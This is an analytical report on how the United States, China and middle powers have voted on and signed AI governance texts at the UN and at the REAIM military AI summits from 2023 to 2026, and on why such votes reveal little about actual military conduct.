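On 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, again without a vote, which set the terms for two permanent bodies, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals and summarise research without prescribing policy. The resolution scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The Dialogue's co-chairs summarise the discussion, so a government can attend without endorsing any conclusion. The Dialogue holds no votes, so there is no voting record for comparing the two powers.

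In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. China, Russia and many American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

This lopsided result is good evidence that Washington was isolated on whether the UN should have such a panel. It is weaker evidence of worldwide enthusiasm, because 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. Despite the American government's opposition, American and Chinese scientists both serve on the panel, so it may preserve some of the professional contact that is being lost as joint research declines.

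The Trump administration refused to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025 but endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit a year later. China supported both. Both texts were voluntary, so the change in the American position is better evidence of which wording and host Washington found acceptable than of any new limit on its developers.

### Summits and votes on military AI

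Middle powers have led most of the diplomacy on military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) and later led a UN resolution on the subject. Each summit has produced a non-binding text. Austria has led the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action.

| Date | Text | Support | United States | China |
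|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action, The Hague | About 60 states | Yes | Yes |
| December 2023 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | 152 for, 4 against, 11 abstaining | For | Abstained |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for action, Seoul | About 60 states | Yes | No |
| December 2024 | UN resolution on military AI | 159 for, 2 against, 5 abstaining | For | For |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining | Against | Abstained |
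| February 2026 | Declaration, A Coruña in Spain | 35 of 85 states present | No | No |

The United States also published a political declaration on military AI in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China has not. Each power has thus been more willing to sign texts that the other did not write.

The fall in signatures at A Coruña has several possible causes. The American government had changed since Seoul, and relations between Washington and its European allies were tense. The text was also somewhat more concrete: it affirmed human responsibility for AI weapons, encouraged clear chains of command and called for states to share information about national oversight where security allowed. The Dutch defence minister compared the problem to a prisoner's dilemma.

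Middle powers also disagree with one another. In 2023 India voted against the resolution on autonomous weapons, and Türkiye, Israel and the UAE abstained. Türkiye and Israel both export armed drones, so stricter rules could reduce their sales and limit their military options.

In 2024, the Netherlands and South Korea won both rivals' votes for a UN resolution on military AI, which asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. This kept the subject on the UN's agenda, much as Sweden's seismologists had done for a test ban, but the REAIM summits have so far produced principles and no monitoring system.

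Rival powers can also reach a private understanding after refusing to sign a multilateral text. Neither the United States nor China signed at A Coruña, but Bessent says Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI nine months later.

### Why a vote says little about conduct

In UN votes on autonomous weapons, the United States voted yes in 2023 and no in 2025. The same Pentagon directive, requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, was in effect both times. The change therefore reflected a new administration's view of UN rule-making more than a new rule for American commanders. The votes alone would wrongly suggest that American practice had reversed.

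China's position, by contrast, sounds stricter than it is. Since 2018, China has said it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But its definition covers only weapons that kill, operate without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be switched off once started, strike indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armed forces would want a weapon they could not switch off. China could comply with such a ban and still build drones that choose their own targets, provided an officer could recall them.

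A government can also vote against a resolution when it agrees with the underlying principle. In late 2025 the United States opposed a UN resolution, led by Mexico, on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, although it had promised three years earlier to keep people in control of its nuclear weapons. Governments may vote this way because they refuse to let other states supervise how they apply the principle.

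Votes and signatures are most useful for showing which forum and wording a government will accept in public. Repeated votes on similar texts show shifts more reliably than signatures at different summits, because governments are answering roughly the same question each time. Votes and signatures are a poor guide to geopolitical alignment, since governments that outvoted the United States on the scientific panel still buy American chips and rely on American protection.

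Evidence of how governments act would have to come from procurement, orders to commanders and investigations of particular attacks, most of which governments keep secret. An Iranian official claimed that American and Israeli use of AI in the war had led to the deaths of 168 students at a school in Minab. The official was speaking in Beijing at what Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* calls WAICO's first summit. Iran was a party to that war, so its claim needs independent checking. The targeting records could help settle what part AI played, but none of the REAIM texts or UN resolutions gives anyone the right to see them.
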